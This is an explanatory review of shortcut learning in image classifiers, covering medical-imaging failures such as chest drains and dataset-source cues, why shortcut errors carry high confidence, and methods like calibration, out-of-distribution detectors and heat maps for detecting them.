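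In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) show how much a label can leave out. They studied a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", some of which a radiologist had re-examined. The original labels marked 92 per cent of the fractures as abnormal, but only 60 per cent of the joints with degenerative disease. The researchers suspect that radiologists often leave out findings that don't matter much for the patient.

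A network trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for images with degenerative disease. The labels explain only part of this gap, because worn joints are also harder to see than metal. But if "abnormal" in these labels means "worth mentioning", a network that classifies some worn joints as normal is giving the answer it was trained to give.

Substitute labels also cause errors outside imaging. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* describes an algorithm, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, that used the cost of patients' health care as a stand-in for how much care they needed. It systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients.

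One precaution is to repeat a result on images that a specialist has labelled directly. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for collapsed lungs. Its main test uses the NIH collection, whose labels come from reports, and its second uses X-rays on which a radiologist outlined each collapsed lung.

### Chest drains and surgical ink

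A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, happens when air gets into the space around the lung. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. A classifier for collapsed lungs is most useful before treatment, when the condition can be life-threatening. But hospitals often take another X-ray after inserting the drain, and that image is still labeled "pneumothorax".

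Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network trained on the NIH collection that had an AUC of 0.87 for collapsed lungs, about the same as the best published result for this kind of network. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The radiologist then found drains in 80 per cent of the test cases. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without, so to a large extent it was detecting patients who had already been treated.

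The shortcut is only part of the reason for the gap. The researchers also expected cases with drains to be easier because they were more common and had more accurate labels, and they did not test the network on the same X-rays with the drains removed. Whatever the cause, the overall figure of 0.87 hid poor performance on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

Testing at another hospital might not reveal this problem, because doctors there would also treat collapsed lungs with drains. Zech and colleagues had pointed out that a shortcut based on common medical practice could work well at new hospitals and still be of little use. In an emergency department, where patients arrive without drains, a classifier that relies on drains could miss the cases it was meant to find.

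Drains also help to explain why earlier studies found that classifiers detected collapsed lungs better in one sex than in the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that the proportion of X-rays with drains differed between men and women. When the researchers balanced the test images by whether they showed a drain, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant, so they attribute a large part of it to the classifiers' reliance on drains.

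Classifiers can also use signs of one disease to predict another. *RoentMod* describes a tool that edits a chest X-ray to add signs of a chosen disease. When researchers added one disease to X-rays of healthy chests, existing classifiers also gave higher scores for other diseases. Some of this may be reasonable, because diseases often occur together, but it is a problem if the doctor wants to know which diseases the image shows.

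Skin-cancer classifiers can rely on the ink marks mentioned earlier, which show whether a doctor was worried about a mole, not whether it is malignant. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* recounts a 2019 test by Winkler and colleagues, in which a classifier rated several harmless moles as more suspicious when there were markings next to them. Its specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly called harmless, fell significantly. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reports 40 per cent more false positives for images with doctors' markings.

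The melanoma study kept images with ink markings in its data. It had no harmless moles, because its task was to tell melanomas that had grown deeper into the skin from those that had not, and all the melanomas needed surgery. The researchers therefore thought the ink mattered less, though they acknowledged that doctors might be more likely to outline thicker, more suspicious-looking melanomas. If so, the ink would also be a clue to how deep a melanoma had grown.

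### COVID-19 and the source of the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Hospitals had published few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so researchers often took all their COVID-19 images from one collection and all the others from a different one. A network trained on these images could label them correctly by recognizing which collection each came from, without learning to detect signs of the disease.

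In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the way these groups did. Their COVID-19 images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific articles and websites, and the rest came from the NIH collection of 112,120. The networks did very well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

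To see what the networks were using, the researchers mapped the pixels that most affected their answers. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows added for publication and the edges of the image. To test the markers' effect, the researchers swapped them between one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the patient without the disease and fell to about one 280th of their original value for the patient with it. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. These figures are for a single pair of X-rays, so they don't show how large the effect usually is.

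Moving the shoulders to the top of a healthy patient's X-ray also raised the classifier's predicted odds of COVID-19. Shoulders tended to be higher in the COVID-19 images because of how the patients were positioned, not because of the virus.

Another possible explanation for the poor results in Spain was that the networks had learned real signs of disease that some of the Spanish patients didn't have. Articles tend to print X-rays with obvious signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and someone can test positive with normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

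They also trained networks on the Spanish images, where the X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. These networks again did well on held-out images and badly on the other collection. The X-rays without COVID-19 came from one hospital, while those with it came from several hospitals and a later period.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that the performance the networks kept on the Spanish data may not all come from detecting signs of disease. Patient positioning differed between people with and without COVID-19 in a similar way in both collections, so a network could use it to classify images from either. A good result at a new hospital is therefore reassuring only if the same shortcut doesn't work there.

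Later work suggests that more careful collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that could respond only to particular shortcuts, such as the sharpness or contrast of an X-ray. These networks could tell COVID-19 images from others in COVIDx, an early open collection put together by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This rules out the tested shortcuts in the curated collections, but not others.

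### Knees, beans and beer

Researchers can also train a network to predict something the image shouldn't reveal. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large study of joint disease. According to Healthcare in Europe, the networks learned to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a 2026 paper on the language people use about AI, calls the accuracy for refried beans moderate.

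Eating beans is not thought to affect how a knee looks on an X-ray. According to Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, the networks used clues such as differences between X-ray machines and markers from the clinics. Diet varies from place to place, so recognising the clinic would help to predict what a patient eats. A knee X-ray may also hint at the patient's sex or weight, which could be related to diet too. Trying to remove the known clues helped only a little, because the networks used others. A network could also learn to predict the year of the X-ray.

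If the researchers had chosen a more plausible label, such as genetic risk of arthritis, the same accuracy might have looked like a discovery. Moderate accuracy on a held-out test is therefore weak evidence that the pictured body part shows what the label describes.

### Four machines of the same model

A classifier can rely on traces of the individual machine that took an image, even if every hospital buys the same model of machine. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, June 2026) shows this for photoacoustic imaging, which sends pulses of laser light into the body and records the ultrasound waves that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. The study compared four machines of one model and found differences in noise and laser energy, as well as faulty sensors that left streaks in the images.

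Two of the machines had taken images of the calves of 295 people, some healthy and some with peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries supplying the legs. The researchers corrected the images for the defects they knew about, which removed most of the visible differences. A network could still identify the machine that took an image, with an AUC of 1.0 from the whole image and 0.98 from a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1 per cent of the image. Detecting the disease from the whole image was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

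The machine was therefore easy to recognise, but recognising it could help a network predict the disease only if one machine had scanned more of the sick patients. The researchers varied the strength of this link, measured by the phi coefficient. Phi is 0 when machine and disease are unrelated and 1 or −1 when each determines the other. If half the patients are ill and each machine scans half of all patients, a phi of 0.25 means that 62.5 per cent of the patients on one machine are ill, compared with 37.5 per cent on the other.

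Networks trained with a phi of 0, meaning no link between machine and disease, did about equally well on images from both machines. Networks trained with a phi of −0.5 did well only on test images with a similar or stronger link, and tended to classify patients imaged on one machine as ill and those imaged on the other as healthy. The bias was visible even at a phi of 0.25 in either direction, which could occur by chance in a small study. When the link was perfect, the networks classified images only by which machine had produced them.

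Balancing the patients corrected the network's answers, but it required leaving out some images from an already small collection, and the network's early layers still carried information about the machine. That information could matter if someone reuses those layers for another task. *SHORTKIT-ML* similarly warns that shortcuts in large pretrained medical networks can spread to many later uses.

The two machines in the patient study were different versions of the same model, so some of the effect may come from the version rather than the individual machine. The researchers also caution that when the machine is harder to recognise or the disease is easier to see, a shortcut may need a stronger link to the disease before it does harm.

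### Checking the data before training

Bender and colleagues borrow two terms from researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. An attribute's utility is how much it reveals about the label, and its detectability is how well a network can infer it from the image. An attribute must have both to serve as a shortcut. In the photoacoustic study, the machine was always detectable, and changing phi changed its utility.

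Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, use these two measures in a tool called G-AUDIT, which examines a dataset before anyone trains a classifier on it. *npj Digital Medicine* has since published the work, according to ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026). For a public collection of 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign, the tool gave these results:

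| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

A picture's height and width have nothing to do with cancer, but they can indicate which camera or clinic it came from. The researchers had resized and cropped every picture to the same dimensions before the test, so the network must have recovered the original size from other traces. ICT Health gives the example of one clinic that sees many cancer patients and puts a ruler in its photographs to track growth, and another that sees mostly harmless moles and uses a different camera. A classifier trained on both clinics' pictures could learn to look for the ruler, and would then have trouble with a picture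 from someone's phone.

The utilities in the table could matter even though they look small. Drenkow and colleagues trained networks with an artificial attribute whose utility they controlled, and estimated from the results that relying on one of the top three attributes in the table could lower the AUC by about 0.2 in the worst case. The tool does not show that any particular classifier relies on these attributes.

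G-AUDIT can rank only attributes that someone has recorded. Ink and rulers aren't in the table, so it could detect them only indirectly, for example through the clinic's usual image size. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes this objection to audits based on recorded attributes in general. Someone also has to decide which attributes are shortcuts, because a dermatologist may have good reason to consider a patient's age but not the height of the photograph.

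### Testing on patients

Medical AI can work despite these failures. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast-cancer screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI found 80.5 per cent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

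A trial like this tests things that a held-out test doesn't. The 80.5 per cent is a share of all the cancers that came to light, including those that doctors diagnosed between screenings. Such cancers count against the AI even if nobody saw anything in the original image, so the result doesn't depend only on a radiologist's reading of it. A held-out collection can include later diagnoses too, but the doctors in it made their decisions without the AI. In the trial, the AI affected which women had further tests, and the researchers could follow what happened to them.

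Random assignment also makes the two groups similar in age, health and clinic, apart from chance differences. If the AI had scored well only by recognising which clinics had more cancer, it would have been little help to the radiologists, who were trying to find the women with cancer within each clinic.

The evidence that AI improved patients' health is less certain. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial also tested radiologists and AI together, so the radiologists may have corrected some of the AI's mistakes. It did not show which features the AI used, so a shortcut that works throughout Swedish screening could have contributed to the good result, and might stop working with different machines or in another country.

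Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Only three had been tested on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

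## Why is the wrong answer given with high confidence?

A classifier that relies on a shortcut often gives its wrong answers with as much confidence as its right ones. If its confidence fell whenever the shortcut stopped working, hospitals could tolerate many of these failures by accepting the confident answers and having a doctor look at the remaining images.

### From scores to probabilities

Confidence is the probability a classifier gives to the label it chooses. The softmax formula computes this probability from the scores. With two labels, only the difference between the higher and the lower score matters:

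confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference))

A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent confidence, a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent, and a difference of 6 gives 99.8 per cent. The formula gives the same confidence whichever feature produced the difference.

A stronger shortcut cue can make a classifier more confident in a mistake. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence from a bird and its background. A pond raises the score for "waterbird" by 3 relative to "landbird", the open sea raises it by 6, and a landbird's beak and feet lower it by 1. The classifier then labels a landbird "waterbird" with 88 per cent confidence beside a pond and 99.3 per cent in front of the sea.

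### Right about the background

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls a classifier perfectly calibrated if its confidence always equals the share of its answers that are right. Out of 100 answers given with 80 per cent confidence, 80 should be right. That share depends on the images, so a classifier calibrated on one collection can be badly miscalibrated on another.

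Take a rule that uses only the background, trained on equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95 per cent of the training images. Since log loss rewards probabilities that match how often each label occurs, the best version of this rule has 95 per cent confidence in every answer. The table shows what happens when the link between bird and background changes:

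| Link between background and bird | Confidence | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Matches 95% of the time, as in training | 95% | 95% |
| Unrelated | 95% | 50% |
| Always reversed | 95% | 0% |

The rule's confidence is the same in every row because water and land look the same as they did in training. The 95 per cent is a correct measure of what the rule learned, which is how often a background like this one comes with the label "waterbird" in the training images. The designer wanted to know how likely the bird itself was to be a waterbird.

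When bird and background are unrelated, the rule's average loss is 1.52. Always assigning each label a probability of 50 per cent would result in a loss of only 0.69, so the rule's confidence makes it worse than guessing with no information.

Even in the training distribution, a rule that identifies birds by their background is 95 per cent confident and always wrong on the one image in twenty where bird and background don't match. It is still perfectly calibrated, because calibration averages those images with the nineteen in twenty that the rule gets right.

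### No way to answer "neither"

A classifier also has to choose from its list of labels, even when none fits. The softmax probabilities always add up to 1, and they depend only on the differences between the labels' scores. Scores of 6 and 0 give 99.8 per cent confidence in the first label, and so do scores of −4 and −10. A picture with little evidence for any label can therefore get the same confidence as one with strong evidence for its label.

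Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks on Waterbirds and then tested them on photographs of land and water without birds. On average, the networks labelled 93.9 per cent of the water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7 per cent of the land scenes "landbird". They also trained networks to recognise grey hair from photographs in which about 83 per cent of the people with grey hair were men. These networks classified 86.5 per cent of bald men as having grey hair.

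### Far from the training data

Confidence can also keep rising as an input moves away from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks that use rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every score is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

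When all the values of almost any input are multiplied by a growing number α, the input eventually stays in one region, where each label's score changes at a steady rate as α increases. One label's score eventually becomes the highest and its lead keeps growing, so the confidence approaches 100 per cent as α grows towards infinity. If the lead grows by 0.5 each time α increases by 1, it goes from 0 to 6 when α increases by 12. The theorem requires that no two labels have exactly the same weights within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

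The theorem does not directly apply to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum. To test for a similar effect in valid images, the researchers scaled up random noise until their networks were 99.9 per cent confident, then brought the pixel values back into the permitted range. Four ordinarily trained networks still had more than 95 per cent confidence on at least 98.7 per cent of these images.

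They also tried less artificial inputs. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 94.9 per cent on its own test images and 80.0 per cent on photographs of house numbers, for which it had no correct label. The researchers then trained a network to give every label an equal probability on noise images, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. Its average confidence was 26.3 per cent on house numbers, but on photographs of other everyday things from the CIFAR-100 collection it was 76.4 per cent, the same as with ordinary training.

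The theorem shows that high confidence is no sign that an input is familiar. But a cow on a beach is much more like a training photograph than scaled-up noise is, so the background rule's mistakes would occur even if the network had low confidence on everything far from its training data.

### Conflicting evidence that has no effect

A classifier that used several cues could become less confident when they conflicted. Suppose the background and the bird's shape each point to the correct label 95 per cent of the time, the two labels are equally common, and the cues' errors are independent. When the cues agree, their label has a 99.7 per cent chance of being correct. When they disagree, each label has a 50 per cent chance. A network that uses only the background is 95 per cent confident in both cases.

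Shah and colleagues trained networks on pictures of a digit above a vehicle, and the networks ignored the vehicle. The researchers warn that methods that use a network's scores or probabilities to detect a shift in the data may fail for this reason. If a network ignores the intended feature, its output won't show when that feature disagrees with the one it uses.

### Why the mistake looks like a proper answer

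The intended rule and the background rule both produce answers such as "waterbird, 95 per cent". The word "waterbird" comes from the designer's list of labels, and the output does not show whether the bird or the water led to it. Anyone who knows what the classifier is for will take the answer to be about the bird.

Checking familiar images is likely to strengthen that impression. If the intended rule is always right, the background rule gives the same answer on 95 per cent of images from the training source. Someone who checks 20 of these images has a 36 per cent chance of finding no mistakes. If they do find one, it looks like an ordinary error, because a classifier with 95 per cent confidence should make about one mistake in 20.

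Looking through the training images can be even more misleading, because a network may have memorised the exceptions, as the one trained on Waterbirds seems to have. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports the same pattern in classifiers chosen for their accuracy on held-out images.

### Adjusting the confidence

Real networks are often overconfident even on images from the training distribution. Guo and colleagues measured this by sorting answers into 15 bands by confidence and comparing the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band, is called the expected calibration error, and it was 16.5 percentage points for a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100. One reason is that cross-entropy training tends to keep making the scores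 larger, as described earlier.

The most effective remedy Guo and colleagues tested for overconfident image classifiers, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same number T before applying softmax. If T is 2, a score difference of 6 becomes 3, and the confidence falls from 99.8 to 95 per cent. The chosen label stays the same. They picked the T that gave the lowest loss on held-out images, which reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error to 1.3 points.

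Temperature scaling works if new images come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, which Guo and colleagues assumed. The background rule is already calibrated on that distribution, so the best temperature T for it is 1, which leaves its confidence unchanged. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applied temperature scaling before searching for the high-confidence errors that remained, so that poor calibration would not explain them.

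In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested several methods on ImageNet photographs with 16 kinds of artificial damage, each at five levels. The median calibration error was 10.2 points for an ordinary network, 7.2 with temperature scaling and 3.2 for an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks. Calibration worsened with more damage under every method. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) likewise found that calibration error increased under shift for all the models it tested, even after temperature scaling.

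Ensembles help when their members make different mistakes. If five networks are 99 per cent confident that a picture shows a cow and five are 99 per cent confident that it shows a camel, the average is 50 per cent for each. But if all ten rely on the ground, the ensemble will still label a cow on sand a camel with 99 per cent confidence. Blur and noise may make networks disagree more than a broken shortcut does, so the results of Ovadia and colleagues probably overstate how much an ensemble would help when all its members share a shortcut.

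Language models can have a similar problem. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) argues that misleading associations in the training text cause models to make false statements confidently and consistently, so common detectors miss them. Asking the same model again does little to expose a mistake if the model repeats it.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested calibration on changes that occur in practice, such as new medical scanners, different tissue stains and new places for camera traps. They trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks. Classifiers built on large networks pretrained on broad image collections were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Ensembles of the classifiers built on pretrained networks did best overall.

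For single networks, including some unrelated pictures of textures when setting the temperature also helped. About one texture for every ten ordinary calibration images worked well, even for medical tasks. However, better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on the original distribution, and adding textures often made ensembles worse.

The background rule shows why there can be a trade-off. Suppose a higher temperature lowers its confidence from 95 to 70 per cent. Where background and bird are unrelated, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 45 points to 20. On the original distribution, the gap grows from zero to 25 points. The rule still makes the same mistakes, and its confidence is still the same for wrong answers as for right ones.

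### Averages that hide a group

Another approach, conformal prediction, returns a set of labels instead of just one. The builder uses held-out images to choose a threshold so that the sets contain the correct label for a target share of images, say 90 per cent. In a task with two labels, a set containing both leaves the label undecided.

Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) tried this on Waterbirds in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*. In one test, the sets contained the correct label for 89 per cent of all test images but only 51 per cent of waterbirds on land. These birds made up 2.5 per cent of the calibration images, so they barely affected the overall figure.

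The researchers then set a separate threshold for each combination of label and shortcut, on Waterbirds and on photographs of celebrities. This raised the share for the worst group by up to 34.5 percentage points without retraining, to between 83 and 89 per cent, depending on the set-up. It made far more difference than switching to training methods designed to help the rare groups. But it can't correct an unknown shortcut, because somebody has to know which shortcut to group the images by.

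Letting a classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low can widen the gaps in accuracy between groups, according to a 2021 study by Jones and colleagues that Octadion and colleagues cite. This could happen if, for example, the network gives confident wrong answers for the waterbirds on land with the strongest land cues and hesitant right answers for those it recognises. Removing the hesitant answers would then leave mostly mistakes in that group.

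### Detecting unfamiliar images

Instead of correcting the confidence, a builder can add a detector that sets unfamiliar images aside. Ming and colleagues compared several detectors on networks trained on Waterbirds, with a background that matched the bird 70 per cent of the time. They set each detector to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, then measured how many unfamiliar ones it wrongly accepted. Some were the land and water scenes without birds, and others were unrelated pictures, such as house numbers:

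| What the detector uses | Scenes without birds accepted | Unrelated pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 74.7% | 47.5% |
| Energy score, computed from all the scores | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| Distance from the features of training images (Mahalanobis) | 69.4% | 0.8% |
| Relations between features (Gram matrices) | 58.3% | 0.7% |

The last two detectors use the network's internal features as well as its final scores, and they catch nearly all the unrelated pictures. But they accept more than half of the scenes with a familiar background and no bird. A builder who tested them only on unrelated pictures would think the problem was almost solved.

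A stronger shortcut also made detection harder. With the energy score, the share of birdless scenes accepted rose from 59.9 per cent when background and bird were unrelated in training to 74.4 per cent when they matched 90 per cent of the time. For one set of unrelated pictures, it rose from 19.7 to 57.4 per cent. These figures varied a lot between the four training runs, but detection also became harder on the other datasets.

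Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that low confidence means a network has trouble choosing between its labels, which is different from an image coming from outside the training distribution. A classifier for cats and dogs can be confident about an aeroplane if the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs. Conversely, ImageNet photographs that contain several labelled objects, such as a desk and a monitor, tend to get low confidence even though they come from the training distribution.

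Detectors that use a network's internal features to spot unfamiliar images have a related weakness, because training doesn't require the network to learn features beyond those it needs to tell its labelled classes apart. In one experiment, a network trained on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was tested on images of dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and a detector based on distances between features had an AUC of 0.537 for telling dogs from the familiar classes, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

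Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, detectors based on scores accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images on average, again with the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues also tested several common remedies:

- Training a network to be uncertain about a set of outside images improved detection of most new kinds of object, but lowered accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered pictures of the familiar ones.
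- Adding a label for "anything else" worked only when the examples resembled what came later. A network for keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its "anything else", rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice.
- Larger networks with more training data did better, but even the largest one tested had features that did not fully separate ImageNet from a similar collection of unfamiliar objects.

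They also object to using disagreement among plausible networks as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. With more training data, fewer networks remain plausible, so the disagreement shrinks, even though unfamiliar images are as common as before.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss many shortcut errors. A waterbird on land belongs to the Waterbirds training distribution, so the detector should accept it. If the classifier is used in a place where half of all waterbirds are on land, every picture may still look like one from the training set. Only the proportions have changed, and a detector that judges one picture at a time cannot measure them. A builder could notice the change by recording both the bird and the background in a sample of new pictures, but this requires a person or another classifier that can recognise the bird.

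## How can one find out what a classifier has learned, and correct it?

A builder who labels each test picture with both its bird and its background can measure accuracy separately for each combination, or group. Suppose the test has 1,000 pictures: 475 waterbirds on water, 475 landbirds on land, 25 waterbirds on land and 25 landbirds on water. A rule that uses only the background gets the first 950 right and the other 50 wrong, so its average accuracy is 95 per cent and its worst-group accuracy is 0 per cent. Ranking by average accuracy would put this rule above a classifier that is right on 92 per cent of every group, even though only the second classifier recognises birds.

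Rare groups are also the hardest to measure. If a classifier is right on 80 per cent of waterbirds on land, a test with 25 such pictures estimates that accuracy with a standard error of 8 percentage points. With only two pictures, a classifier that is right half the time has a one-in-four chance of a perfect score.

Testing by group works only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of and recorded. A shifted test, such as one on X-rays from another hospital, needs no list of groups, but it reveals only the shortcuts that stop working there. A shortcut like the chest drains might still work at the other hospital, and the test would then miss it.

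### Changing one thing at a time

A more direct test is to edit a picture, leave everything else as it was, and compare the two answers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned this into a score. They took images that a network did not assign to a particular class, added the suspected cue to each, and counted how many moved into that class:

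reliance score = images that move into the class ÷ images tested

If adding a hospital's tag to 200 hand X-rays makes a network call 180 of them "pre-puberty", the network's score for that cue and class is 0.9. The researchers counted a network as relying on a cue if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

Removing a cue can reveal something else. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird more or less often. They then tested them on ordinary Waterbirds pictures and on the same kinds of birds against plain grey:

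| Training pictures | Worst group, ordinary pictures | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row had trained on no pictures of birds on the wrong background, yet it recognised birds on grey about as well as the others. It had learned what the birds look like, but the background had more influence on its answers. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's scores for a picture were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone. All these networks had already trained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, so a network trained from scratch might do worse.

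Both tests start from a person's suspicion, but an algorithm called a counterfactual explainer can propose the edits itself. It looks for a small, realistic change to an image that reverses the network's answer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* gives an example with a network trained to recognise smiles in photographs whose watermark was usually bolder when the person was smiling. For one unsmiling face, the explainer changed the mouth, the intended feature. For another, it left the mouth alone and made the watermark bolder. The change has to look realistic, because otherwise the search tends to find the faint pixel patterns of an adversarial example, which a person can't interpret. A person still has to compare the two pictures and decide whether the change should have mattered.

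### Heat maps

A heat map colours each part of a picture according to how much it contributed to the classifier's answer. One common method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the score for the chosen label and works backwards through the network. Each unit passes its share of the score back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit's share is 3 points and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2 to its sum, the inputs receive 2 points and 1 point. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the values on the pixels add up to the original score.

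The best-known demonstration used a deliberately bad classifier. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

They showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right. The other two were a husky on snow, labelled "wolf", and a wolf without snow, labelled "husky". The students then saw the same ten photographs with the parts that had most influenced each answer:

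| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Snow is easy to see, the classifier's two mistakes suggested that it was relying on snow, and nearly half the students had named it before they saw any explanation. The experiment also had no comparison group that took a second look without explanations. It is therefore good evidence that explanations can confirm what people already suspect, but weaker evidence that they can make people suspect a problem.

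In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a shortcut that nobody had planted. They examined a neural network and a Fisher vector model, an older kind of image classifier. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well, but the Fisher vector model's heat maps often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

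The researchers edited images to test whether the tag the heat map had highlighted affected the models' predictions. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" prediction but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's prediction from "car" to "horse".

The neural network had a different shortcut, which the researchers missed when they looked through its heat maps for all 20 classes. They had padded the edges of pictures to make them square, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The network used this padding to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers found this only with spectral relevance analysis, which groups similar heat maps so that a person can inspect a few clusters instead of thousands of pictures. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's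 answers.

### When nobody suspects the shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help someone who does not know what to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs, and trained some networks that relied on the cue and some that did not. They compared heat maps, a method that measures how sensitive a network is to concepts the user chooses, and a method that lists the training images that most influenced an answer.

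Heat maps highlighted the tag when it was in the picture, whether the network relied on it or ignored it. The researchers scored how closely each heat map resembled an ideal one that marked only the tag, counting anything above 0.75 as very similar. For dog photographs, the four heat-map methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 with networks that used the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 with networks that did not. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

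They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a classifier that relied on one was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. So the explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among people who had been warned, only those who used the concept method rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

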